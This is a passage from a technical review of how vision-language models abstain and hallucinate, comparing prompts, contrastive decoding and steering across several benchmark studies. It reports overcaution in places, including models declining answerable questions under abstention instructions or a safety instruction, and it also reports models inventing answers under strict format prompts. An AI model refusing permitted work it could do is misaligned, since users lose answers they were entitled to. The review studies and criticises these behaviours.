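Bangde and Roy report that IECD2 cut the share of LLaVA's captions with false objects by over 85%, from 20.0% to 2.96%. However, the ordinary prompt gave 4.48% in their own test, and the reduction from that figure is 34%.

The 20.0% baseline seems to come from another study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Internal Fact-based Contrastive Decoding* (2025), which gives identical baseline figures for both LLaVA and InstructBLIP. That study used the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." and its own random sample of photographs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of IECD2.

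Caption length probably matters even more. Bangde and Roy limited captions to 20 to 64 tokens. Bendre and colleagues used an almost identical request for detail but allowed up to 1,024 tokens, and half of LLaVA's captions contained a false object even with greedy decoding. Both figures are for ordinary prompts, so an evidence-only instruction can't explain the gap between that 50% and Bangde and Roy's 4.48%. The length limit is the most obvious explanation.

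The choice of photographs also affects the results. In a separate test on one sample of 500, 4.71% of IECD2's captions had a false object, higher than the ordinary prompt's 4.48% in the comparison above.

AMBER also measures coverage, so it shows the loss of detail better, but the baseline is a problem here too. In Bangde and Roy's table, coverage for LLaVA rose from 38.0% with the ordinary prompt to 40.5% with IECD2, and the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 44.5% to 5.6%. Yet they write that coverage fell. The baseline figures are probably shifted by one column. *Octopus* (2025), a study of a method that switches between several kinds of contrast, gives 44.5% as the coverage for the same model, with a false object in 31.0% of its descriptions.

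If those are the right figures, coverage fell from 44.5% to 40.5% and the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 31.0% to 5.6%. For InstructBLIP, coverage fell from 44.4% to 39.6% and the false-object share from 31.8% to 10.4%. Each model mentioned about a tenth fewer real objects, which would be acceptable for so large a fall in errors. But if the baselines came from studies with other length limits, part of both changes could be due to shorter descriptions. The result also depends on the mixing rule. With four other measures of disagreement between the branches, coverage was only about 35%, with no fewer false objects.

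On POPE, the evidence-only prompt told the models to use "only visible evidence", not to guess, and to answer only yes or no. IECD2 raised LLaVA's accuracy on the random version from 83.3% to 88.1%, but the baseline again matches the 2025 study, which used sampling. Yin and colleagues got 87.1% with greedy decoding and no such instruction. The published accuracy and F1 imply that LLaVA with IECD2 answered "Yes" for 79.6% of the objects that were present and 3.4% of those that were absent, compared with 76.3% and 2.1% in Yin and colleagues' test. If the set-ups were otherwise similar, the ban on guessing did not make LLaVA less likely to answer "Yes".

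Both models that Bangde and Roy tested date from 2023. Newer models might follow such instructions more closely, or make fewer errors that prompting could prevent.

### Giving the model a way to decline

As with text, permission to abstain can help in cases that an evidence-only instruction does not cover. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of giving this permission in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. They made ordinary multiple-choice questions about pictures unanswerable by removing the correct option (820 questions), substituting the options from another question (919), or substituting an unrelated picture (356).

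For each pair of original and altered questions, a model earned a point only if it answered the original correctly and declined the altered one. It had to do both with the options in every rotated order. A model that always declines or always answers therefore scores zero on this measure, called dual accuracy.

One remedy added an option, such as "None of the above". The other added an instruction, such as "If all the options are incorrect, answer F. None of the above." The table shows dual accuracy for five of the seven models.

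| Model | Answer removed: plain | Option | Instruction | Wrong picture: plain | Option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 39.3% | 31.7% |
| CogVLM 17B | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 18.3% | 18.2% | 38.8% | 29.8% | 37.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% | 53.4% | 50.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4V | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 57.9% |

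Without the instruction, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM almost never answered both halves of a pair correctly. The instruction brought LLaVA-NeXT 34B's accuracy on pairs with a mismatched picture to within about 8 points of its accuracy on the original questions alone, but it made GPT-4V slightly worse. With the instruction, CogVLM replied "None of the above" even to most of the answerable questions.

Miyai and colleagues found the same trade-off in most of the models. The instruction helped these models recognize unanswerable questions but lowered their accuracy on answerable ones, because they rejected some of those too. Text models given strict instructions about a passage had a similar problem.

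The comparison between the two remedies isn't entirely fair, because the version with the added option also included an instruction to answer directly with a letter from the given choices. In preliminary tests, that instruction had made models much worse at declining to answer, which may be why LLaVA-NeXT 34B did so badly with the added option. These models are now old, so the results are more useful as a warning about wording than as an estimate for current systems.

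Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, made subtler changes to pictures and questions. They replaced a noun, negated the question, substituted a similar picture, masked the relevant object, or covered it with another part of the picture. At least three people then judged whether each question still had an answer. In one test, the researchers added a hint that the model could "simply reply 'unanswerable'". With one worked example in the prompt, the hint raised the accuracy of Otter, a small open model, from 10.5% to 59.6%. It raised the accuracy of Open-Flamingo, another small model, from 45.3% to 55.1% with one worked example, but by only 0.4 points with three.

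Otter's large improvement came with a hint that gave away much of the answer. The hint included the reason people had given for rejecting that particular question, such as its being unclear. Guo and colleagues also added the hint only to unanswerable questions, so the test doesn't measure how many good answers it would have suppressed. A user can't supply such a hint without already knowing that the question has no answer.

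### Videos with a hidden outcome

TRAPSBench tests the wording more cleanly, and on newer models. Pramono and colleagues used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions about videos. In some pairs, one video shows the outcome and the other hides it behind a wall. In others, the second video stops before a tumbling die or a falling ball comes to rest. The remaining pairs use the same video for both questions, but the second is unanswerable, for example because it asks about a ball of a color that doesn't appear.

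The ordinary system prompt described the model as part of a robot and did not mention abstention. The other version added only one sentence, which told the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing if there was not enough evidence. Each cell below gives the result without the sentence and then with it. Accuracy is for the answerable questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable |
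|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% → 72% | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% → 71% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% → 66% | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 70% → 71% | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54% → 52% | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% → 46% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 35% → 33% | 35% → 46% | 9.6% → 12.7% |

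For the large models, this is one of the best results for any instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from answering 70% of the unanswerable questions to 17%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The small open models were less selective. Qwen3-VL 8B's abstention rate rose by 11 percentage points on the unanswerable questions, but also by 8 points on the answerable ones.

Gemma's extra abstentions may have been less harmful than they seem. Its abstention rate on answerable questions rose by nearly 23 points, but its accuracy fell by only one point, so most of the extra abstentions apparently replaced wrong answers. The scoring may exaggerate how many did, because a reply that declined to answer could still count as correct if it mentioned the right answer in its reasoning.

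The sentence also reversed which of two versions of the large Qwen3-VL model abstained more often on the unanswerable questions. Without it, the version trained to reason at length abstained on 29% of them and the standard version on 38%. With it, the reasoning version abstained on 74% and the standard version on 66%. The reasoning version often wrote down doubts and then answered anyway, much like the text models that identified a missing number in a math problem. An explicit instruction seems to make it more likely to abstain when it has such doubts.

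With the ordinary prompt, the models were typically about four times as likely to abstain when the question was faulty as when the video did not show the outcome. A question about a nonexistent color is obviously faulty, whereas a video of an unfinished dice roll looks ordinary. In a sample of failures from six models, 87% to 99% of each model's unsupported answers included something the video did not show.

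### What the models detect but do not say

Pramono and colleagues also looked for signs in the models' activations that a video couldn't answer the question. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen3-VL 8B for one kind of pair and tested it on another. In the best case, it ranked an unanswerable example above an answerable one 91% of the time. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because they used the test results to choose which layer of the model to read. The classifier worked about as well when they included only unanswerable examples to which the model had given an unsupported answer, so the activations contained information about the missing evidence even when the model's answers didn't reflect it.

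Steering results suggest how the added sentence helps. As mentioned earlier, steering could push Qwen3-VL 8B towards abstention only when the prompt invited "I don't know". On answerable videos, steering raised its abstention from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt and from 11% to 54% with the added sentence. The sentence apparently lets a signal that is already present affect the reply. Gemma 4 E4B showed a weaker version of this pattern. LLaVA-Video abstained far more when steered, with or without the added sentence, so the explanation doesn't apply to every model.

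The signal also generalized better for some kinds of missing evidence than for others. Pramono and colleagues took a direction from one kind of example and used it to steer Qwen3-VL 8B on another. Directions from the pairs with hidden outcomes or questions about unobservable details raised abstention on answerable questions to 75%, while directions from the cut-off videos and their impossible questions raised it to only 15%. The researchers suggest that a wall makes it obvious that something is missing, whereas a video that stops early looks complete.

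All the videos are simulations of simple physical scenes, so we can't tell from the results how well the same sentence would work on a blurred medical scan or real traffic footage, where it is less clear what counts as enough evidence.

### Pictures that are missing or unrelated

A user may also forget to attach a picture or attach the wrong one. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detect Before You Leap* by asking 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, questions about medical images, documents, text in photographs, exam problems and videos. They asked each question with the right picture, an unrelated picture of the same kind, a picture of a different kind, and a black image.

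The main measure, the mirage rate, is the share of all questions that had a wrong or black picture and that the model answered anyway. Three quarters of the questions had such a picture, so a model that always answers scores 75%. With the basic prompt, the models scored between 57.3% and 75.0%. Even the most cautious model therefore answered 76% of the questions it should have declined (57.3 divided by 75), and the least cautious answered all of them.

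Miah and colleagues then used a structured prompt that asked models both to answer the question and to judge whether the picture matched it. Strong models caught some of the mismatches, but weak ones still classified most pictures as relevant. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a large open model, correctly classified 88.7% of all cases as related, unrelated or blank. Asking a model to check the picture can therefore help, but only if the model is good enough at checking.

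A separate program that compares the question with the picture can do this before the model answers. Miah and colleagues' detector let through only 10% of the wrong or black pictures, but its overall accuracy was 83.5%, so it may have rejected up to 36% of the matching pictures. We would need the exact share to know whether the detector is a better choice than the prompt.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that these errors come from training. A model can often predict the right answer from the question alone, so it can do nearly as well in training if it ignores the picture. Training also includes no examples of how to respond when the picture is missing, so the model answers as if it had seen the picture most likely to accompany the question. That picture tends to show something noteworthy. For example, a model asked about a missing chest X-ray could report a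 disease.

Telling a model that the picture is missing can change how it answers, even when the prompt still asks for an answer. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without their pictures, first with a prompt that didn't mention the missing picture and then with one that did and asked for the best possible guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. Even its correct answers were unsupported, since it had no picture. The test doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 would have abstained if the prompt had invited it to.

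Instructions about format can also make models less likely to decline to answer. OpenAI removed the pictures from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often its models still tried to answer (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Some prompts had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer".

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
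|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

Strict format requirements made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, but the newer GPT-5.2 attempted far more answers under them than under lenient ones. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had prioritized following the format over abstaining. An integer-only prompt leaves no valid way to report that the chart is missing, so a model that follows it exactly has to invent a number. As with demands for brevity, the prompt can avoid this by allowing a short abstention, such as −1. The strict format was only part of the problem, though, because GPT-5.2 still attempted an answer more than half the time under the lenient requirements.

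## Abstention instructions and contrastive decoding used together

An instruction can make a model abstain, and contrastive decoding is meant to improve the answers it does give. For text models, Lee and colleagues found that combining context-aware decoding with an evidence-only instruction produced a larger gain on false passages than either did alone. An instruction to abstain is harder to combine with contrastive decoding, because the subtraction step in the decoding can cancel the instruction's effect.

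Contrastive decoding doesn't indicate when a model should abstain. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested VCD, which subtracts the predictions a model makes from a noisy copy of the picture, on sorting 300 questions about photographs into answerable and unanswerable. Half were unanswerable, so guessing would score 50%. VCD scored 50% with one Qwen2.5-VL model and 46% with another. Asking models whether the question could be answered from the picture worked much better. Eight open models identified 78% of the unanswerable questions this way, though they also rejected 23% of the answerable ones. When simply given the questions, they abstained on only 11% of the unanswerable ones.

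### Scoring answers and abstentions together

*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared an abstention instruction, VCD and several combinations of the two on nine open image models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models were asked to name the dish in 2,424 photographs from Food-101, 24 for each of 101 dishes. In the other, they were asked 512 questions from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind users. All the methods used greedy decoding.

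VizWiz officially labels unanswerable questions, and 166 of the 512 questions had that label. Every Food-101 photograph has a correct answer, so the researchers judged abstention there by what each model could recognize. They counted an abstention as justified if the model did not rank the correct dish first among the 101 names and also got it wrong in ten sampled attempts.

Their main score is decision utility:

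decision utility = (right answers + justified abstentions) / all questions

On VizWiz, an answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on how well it agrees with people's answers. Wrong answers and unjustified abstentions score 0.

A model can get a respectable score by never answering. On Food-101, InternVL3.5 would have scored 44% by always abstaining, compared with 29% using either method Zhang and colleagues propose. The standard for a justified abstention is also strict. Qwen2.5-VL named the wrong dish in about 70% of the photographs, but abstention counted as justified in only 16%, so many abstentions that would have prevented an error earned no credit.

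### How the contrast removes abstentions

Plain VCD abstained 3 times in 21,816 Food-101 responses, and the same models without VCD abstained only 14 times, according to the published counts. The prompt asked only for the name of a dish, so these results are little evidence of how contrastive decoding affects abstention.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of inviting abstention in the prompt by comparing four predictions of the next token. With the ordinary prompt, a token has log probability c in the main branch, which receives the clear picture, and r in the reference branch, which receives the noisy one. With the abstention instruction added, these log probabilities become g and h. The instruction therefore changes the token's log probability by g − c in the main branch and h − r in the reference branch.

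The first obstacle is the plausibility filter, which excludes tokens much less likely than the main branch's top choice. The researchers checked whether the first token of an abstention passed this filter at the start of 875 responses. With the ordinary prompt, it never did. With the instruction, it passed in 282 cases, but the rate varied by model, from 84 of 96 for Qwen2.5-VL to none of 88 for Gemma 3.

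A token that passes must still survive the subtraction. If both branches receive the instruction, its score is

(1 + α)g − αh = [(1 + α)c − αr] + (g − c) + α[(g − c) − (h − r)]

The first bracket is the plain VCD score, and the next term is the instruction effect in the main branch. The last term compares the instruction effects in the two branches. If the instruction favors abstention more strongly in the reference branch, this term lowers the score of abstaining relative to answering. That happened in 147 of the 199 cases in which both the abstention and a specific answer passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because a noisy picture already makes the model more likely to express uncertainty.

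Another of their tests supports this account. When they told both branches of Qwen2.5-VL to abstain with the word "UNKNOWN", the model abstained on 32% of the photographs. When they gave the reference branch a different word or phrase and kept the main branch's instruction the same, the model abstained on 84% to 88%. Presumably the reference branch was now raising the probability of a different token, so the subtraction no longer suppressed "UNKNOWN".

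Leaving the instruction out of the reference branch causes the opposite problem:

(1 + α)g − αr = [(1 + α)c − αr] + (1 + α)(g − c)

This multiplies the instruction's effect by 1 + α, doubling it at the usual α of 1. With the wordings chosen for the main results, Qwen2.5-VL then abstained on 2,327 of the 2,424 photographs and LLaVA-1.6 on 2,373.

### Keeping the instruction effect at its original size

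Zhang and colleagues' remedy, instruction-preserving decoding, calculates the contrast from the two predictions without the instruction and adds it to the main prediction with the instruction:

g + α(c − r) = [(1 + α)c − αr] + (g − c)

The instruction effect is now counted exactly once, whatever the value of α. The filter uses g, so the instruction can also help the abstention token pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues prove that no other fixed weighting of g, c and r both preserves the instruction effect and matches plain VCD when there is no instruction.

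A photograph of beef carpaccio that LLaVA-1.6 got wrong in all ten attempts illustrates the method. The margin for abstaining is the log probability (or combined score) of the first abstention token minus that of "Toast", a wrong answer. With the ordinary prompt, the margin was −12.56 for the clear picture and −11.55 for the noisy one. The instruction raised these to +1.44 and +3.06. The table shows how each method combines the margins, with α = 1.

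| Method | Calculation | Margin for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VCD | 2c − r | −13.58 |
| Instruction without contrast | g | +1.44 |
| VCD, instruction in both branches | 2g − h | −0.19 |
| VCD, instruction in main branch only | 2g − r | +14.42 |
| Instruction-preserving VCD | g + c − r | +0.42 |

The model answers "Toast" with the instruction in both branches and abstains with the repair. It would also have abstained with the instruction and no contrast, by a wider margin. Adding VCD lowered that margin by 1.63, and the repair restored only 0.61. The other 1.02 is unrelated to the instruction. Even with the ordinary prompt, the noise made abstaining more likely relative to "Toast", so subtracting the noisy prediction still lowers the margin for abstaining.

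The same thing happened on a larger scale with LLaVA-1.6 on the Food-101 photographs, where abstention was justified on 949. The model abstained on 287 of these with the instruction alone, 33 with the instruction in both branches of VCD, and 66 with the repair. The repair therefore recovered only a small part of the justified abstentions lost to the contrast. But both versions of VCD got more dishes right, 852 of 2,424 compared with 689 for the instruction alone.

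### The instruction against the contrast

Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on Food-101, using a single wording of the instruction that told the model to abstain by replying "UNKNOWN". The table shows decision utility in percent.

| Model | Neither | VCD | Instruction | Both | Both, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.4 | 28.3 | 38.5 | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34.2 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 37.9 |
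| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 41.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 54.0 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 30.6 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 35.7 | 37.8 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 34.7 |
| Average | 39.0 | 40.5 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 41.8 |

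The instruction alone beat VCD alone on five of the nine models, including three of the five that the study treats in most detail (the first five in the table). The two methods' averages are almost equal. The repaired combination has the highest average, less than a point above the unrepaired combination, but it was the best method for only two models.

Decision utility favors the instruction in this comparison because it rewards abstentions, which plain VCD was never asked to make. A simple alternative score gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for any abstention. By this score, which we can calculate from the published counts, the instruction beat VCD on six of the nine models, though only slightly on LLaVA-1.6. The ranking reversed for Qwen3-VL, with 16.9 points per 100 questions for the instruction and 13.9 for VCD. On Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction scored 8.7 and VCD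 scored −43.3. The instruction's success on that model doesn't depend on credit for abstaining, since wrong answers fell from about 70% of the questions to 16%, while right answers fell only from 30% to 25%.

The instruction was meant only to permit abstention, but it evidently also changed how accurately the models named dishes. LLaVA-OneVision abstained once in 2,424 questions, yet its share of right answers fell from 30.6% to 25.8%. InternVL3.5 abstained 37 times, and its share of right answers rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

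VCD did better here than in the tests for false objects. It improved on plain greedy decoding for seven of the nine models, so the gain can't come from less random word choice. But it lowered all nine models' answer scores on VizWiz.

### Choosing the wording

The comparison above used one wording of the instruction, but Zhang and colleagues tried three others on some of the models, with "UNCLEAR", "UNSURE" or "I cannot identify it" as the reply. For Qwen2.5-VL with the instruction alone, decision utility ranged from 38.5% to 47.8%, a 9.3-point difference that is larger than the difference between most of the methods.

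Decision utility can also hide a drastic change in behavior. When LLaVA-1.6's abstention reply was changed from "UNKNOWN" to "I cannot identify it", the model went from abstaining in 30% of the cases where abstention was justified to 95%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 28.4% to 8.7%. Its decision utility rose from 40.3% to 45.8%, although it had become nearly useless for identifying food.

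Gemma 3 barely responded to any of the four wordings on Food-101, abstaining at most once, although it did respond on VizWiz. Preserving the instruction's effect can't help if that effect is too small for abstention to pass the filter.

For their main results, the researchers chose the best wording for each model and method on a separate set of 404 photographs. Instruction-preserving VCD then beat every standard baseline on eight of the nine models, all except Gemma 3. However, only one of those baselines, a method from another study described below, had an abstention instruction. A more demanding comparison is with the instruction alone in its best wording. On the five models for which Zhang and colleagues report all four wordings, the instruction alone did better on three and instruction-preserving VCD on two:

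| Model | Best wording alone | Instruction-preserving VCD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 46.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 55.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 54.7% | 53.1% |

The first column has an unfair advantage because the best wording was chosen using the test questions themselves. Still, the combination was clearly better than a well-chosen instruction alone for only one of the five models, LLaVA-1.6.

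Giving the instruction only to the main branch doubles its effect, which is sometimes better than keeping the effect at its original size. On four models, this produced higher decision utility than the repair, including 43.7% against 38.7% for Phi-3.5-Vision. These models abstained little to begin with, so a stronger effect was useful.

### Fewer errors and fewer answers on VizWiz

On VizWiz, instruction-preserving VCD had higher decision utility than every standard baseline on all nine models. The table compares instruction-preserving VCD with ordinary greedy decoding without an abstention instruction. The last column gives the score without credit for abstaining, in points per 100 questions. An answer that matches any of people's answers scores its level of agreement with them, an answer that matches none loses 1 point, and an abstention scores 0.

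| Model | Answer score | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | No credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.3 → 14.0 | 23% → 79% | 1% → 35% | −31 → −18 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 29.2 → 26.5 | 11% → 69% | 0% → 18% | −29 → −4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 24.4 → 16.4 | 11% → 51% | 0% → 11% | −38 → −38 |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.5 → 27.2 | 16% → 70% | 0% → 17% | −7 → −4 |
| Gemma 3 | 14.4 → 11.7 | 3% → 39% | 1% → 10% | −65 → −54 |

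MiniCPM had the best trade-off, losing less than a tenth of its answer score. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly half, and 120 of its 251 abstentions were on questions that had an answer. A blind user who photographs a medicine label may prefer no answer to a wrong one, but would get little use from a system that so often abstains when the label is legible.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that their methods also improve the score that gives no credit for abstaining. The methods beat plain VCD on all nine models, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 10 or 100 points. But plain VCD is a weak baseline on VizWiz. Compared with ordinary greedy decoding at a penalty of 1, instruction-preserving VCD scored higher on seven models and slightly lower on InternVL3.5 and Qwen3.5. A second version, which uses M3ID's image-free reference, scored higher on all nine.

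Most of the scores are still negative, while a model that always abstains gets 0. Only the M3ID version beat that, on two models. When the penalty was 10 or 100 points per error, no method scored above 0. The study doesn't report results for the instruction alone on VizWiz, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required contrastive decoding.

A model can abstain without justification even when it has recognized what is in the picture. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found that a safety instruction made several models decline to report objects that they described correctly without it. The picture still influenced their predictions when they declined.

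The repair also took 41% longer on average than VCD with the instruction in both branches. It needs three predictions per token, whereas the instruction alone needs one.

### Contrastive Decoding with Abstention

*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposed Contrastive Decoding with Abstention (CDA), a method for text models that sets the weight of the abstention instruction at each token. CDA combines three predictions. The first, *m*, uses the question alone and so relies on the model's memory. The second, *s*, adds a passage, and the third, *a*, also adds an instruction that permits abstention.

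combined score = w(m) × m + w(s) × s + w(a) × a, where w(a) = 1 − w(m) − w(s)

The first two weights depend on how confident the model is. CDA measures this by entropy, which is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Since some prompts make a model sound confident whatever the question, CDA also runs each prompt with the placeholders "[QUESTION]" and "[CONTEXT]" in place of the real text. It then calculates how far the real text lowers the entropy, as a share of the placeholder entropy. If u(m) and u(s) are these shares, with negative values set to 0, the weights are

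w(m) = u(m)² / [u(m) + u(s)] and w(s) = u(s)² / [u(m) + u(s)]

Suppose the passage lowers the entropy by 80% and memory doesn't lower it at all. The passage then gets a weight of 0.8 and the abstention prompt 0.2. If each source lowers it by 10%, they get 0.05 each and the abstention prompt gets 0.9. CDA uses these weights to average the predictions instead of subtracting one from another, so it doesn't cancel the instruction as VCD can.

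Kim and colleagues tested CDA on questions sorted by whether the model could answer them without a passage. They counted a question as answerable if the model got at least eight of ten sampled attempts right, and as unanswerable if it got none right. They left out everything in between, which makes the test cleaner but easier than ordinary use. Each question appeared once with a helpful passage and once with a similar but unhelpful one. The model was supposed to abstain only when it could not answer without a passage and the passage it got was unhelpful, which was a quarter of the cases.

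The table shows approximate results per 100 questions for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, calculated from the published scores. Adaptive contrast weighs the model's memory against the passage but has no abstention prompt. First-step branching picks whichever of the three prompts gives the most confident first token and uses that prompt for the whole answer.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Justified abstentions | Unjustified abstentions |
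|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 48 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive contrast | 62 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention instruction | 38 | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| First-step branching | 49 | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| CDA | 52 | 18 | 15 | 15 |

CDA gave 14 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones than the abstention instruction alone. The error rate among answers was similar, at 25% with CDA and 27% with the instruction alone. The additional answers are an improvement because the instruction alone had made the model decline more than a third of the questions it could have answered. First-step branching gave most of this benefit with a much simpler rule.

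Without the placeholder prompts, CDA's results on all three question sets were almost identical to those of the abstention instruction alone. Carrying 70% of each token's weights over to the next, to keep the weights from changing abruptly, added about one right answer per 100 on Natural Questions.

CDA did not score highest in every test. On HotpotQA with Llama 2 7B, its F1 for abstention was 42.4%, below the plain instruction's 48.7%. Kim and colleagues tested only short answers with a single passage.

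CDA's results on image models were erratic. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Food-101, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's decision utility from 30.4% to 37.6%, but reduced Qwen3-VL's correct answers from 53.9% to 2.8%, with almost no abstentions. They found that the weight of the abstention prompt was negative at 145 of 803 token positions. A negative weight subtracts the prediction made with the abstention instruction, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

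CDA's failure on images may be due partly, or even mainly, to a misprint in the formula for u. In Kim and colleagues' paper, the formula subtracts the placeholder entropy from the real one, which would give a source more weight the more uncertain it left the model. Their text describes the reverse, as above. Zhang and colleagues give the formula as printed, which allows u to exceed 1 and make the abstention weight negative. This can't happen with the formula that matches the description.

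### Combining the instruction with steering

Activation steering, like contrastive decoding, can interact badly with an abstention instruction. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered LLaVA-1.6, the model Zhang and colleagues studied, by changing its activations as it read the prompt. They strengthened three features associated with abstaining and weakened three associated with answering, with a larger change when the abstention features were already active. They also steered a small Qwen3.5 model on math problems.

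For UNK-VQA and the math problems, each cell shows accuracy on answerable questions and then the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The last column shows dual accuracy on Miyai and colleagues' questions whose answer options were taken from another question.

| Method | UNK-VQA | Math problems | Mismatched options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.5% / 33.2% | 71.3% / 71.0% | 37.2% |
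| Instruction | 6.1% / 93.8% | 67.5% / 82.4% | 50.5% |
| Steering | 31.5% / 50.3% | 69.2% / 88.2% | 45.5% |
| Both | 4.0% / 95.8% | 50.7% / 93.2% | 55.5% |

On UNK-VQA, the instruction alone made LLaVA-1.6 decline almost everything, so steering could add few abstentions. On the math problems, each method worked fairly well alone, but combining them lowered accuracy by about 17 points compared with the instruction alone and raised abstention on unanswerable problems by 11 points. With mismatched options, the combination worked better than either method alone. A developer can't predict from the separate results whether combining two methods will help.
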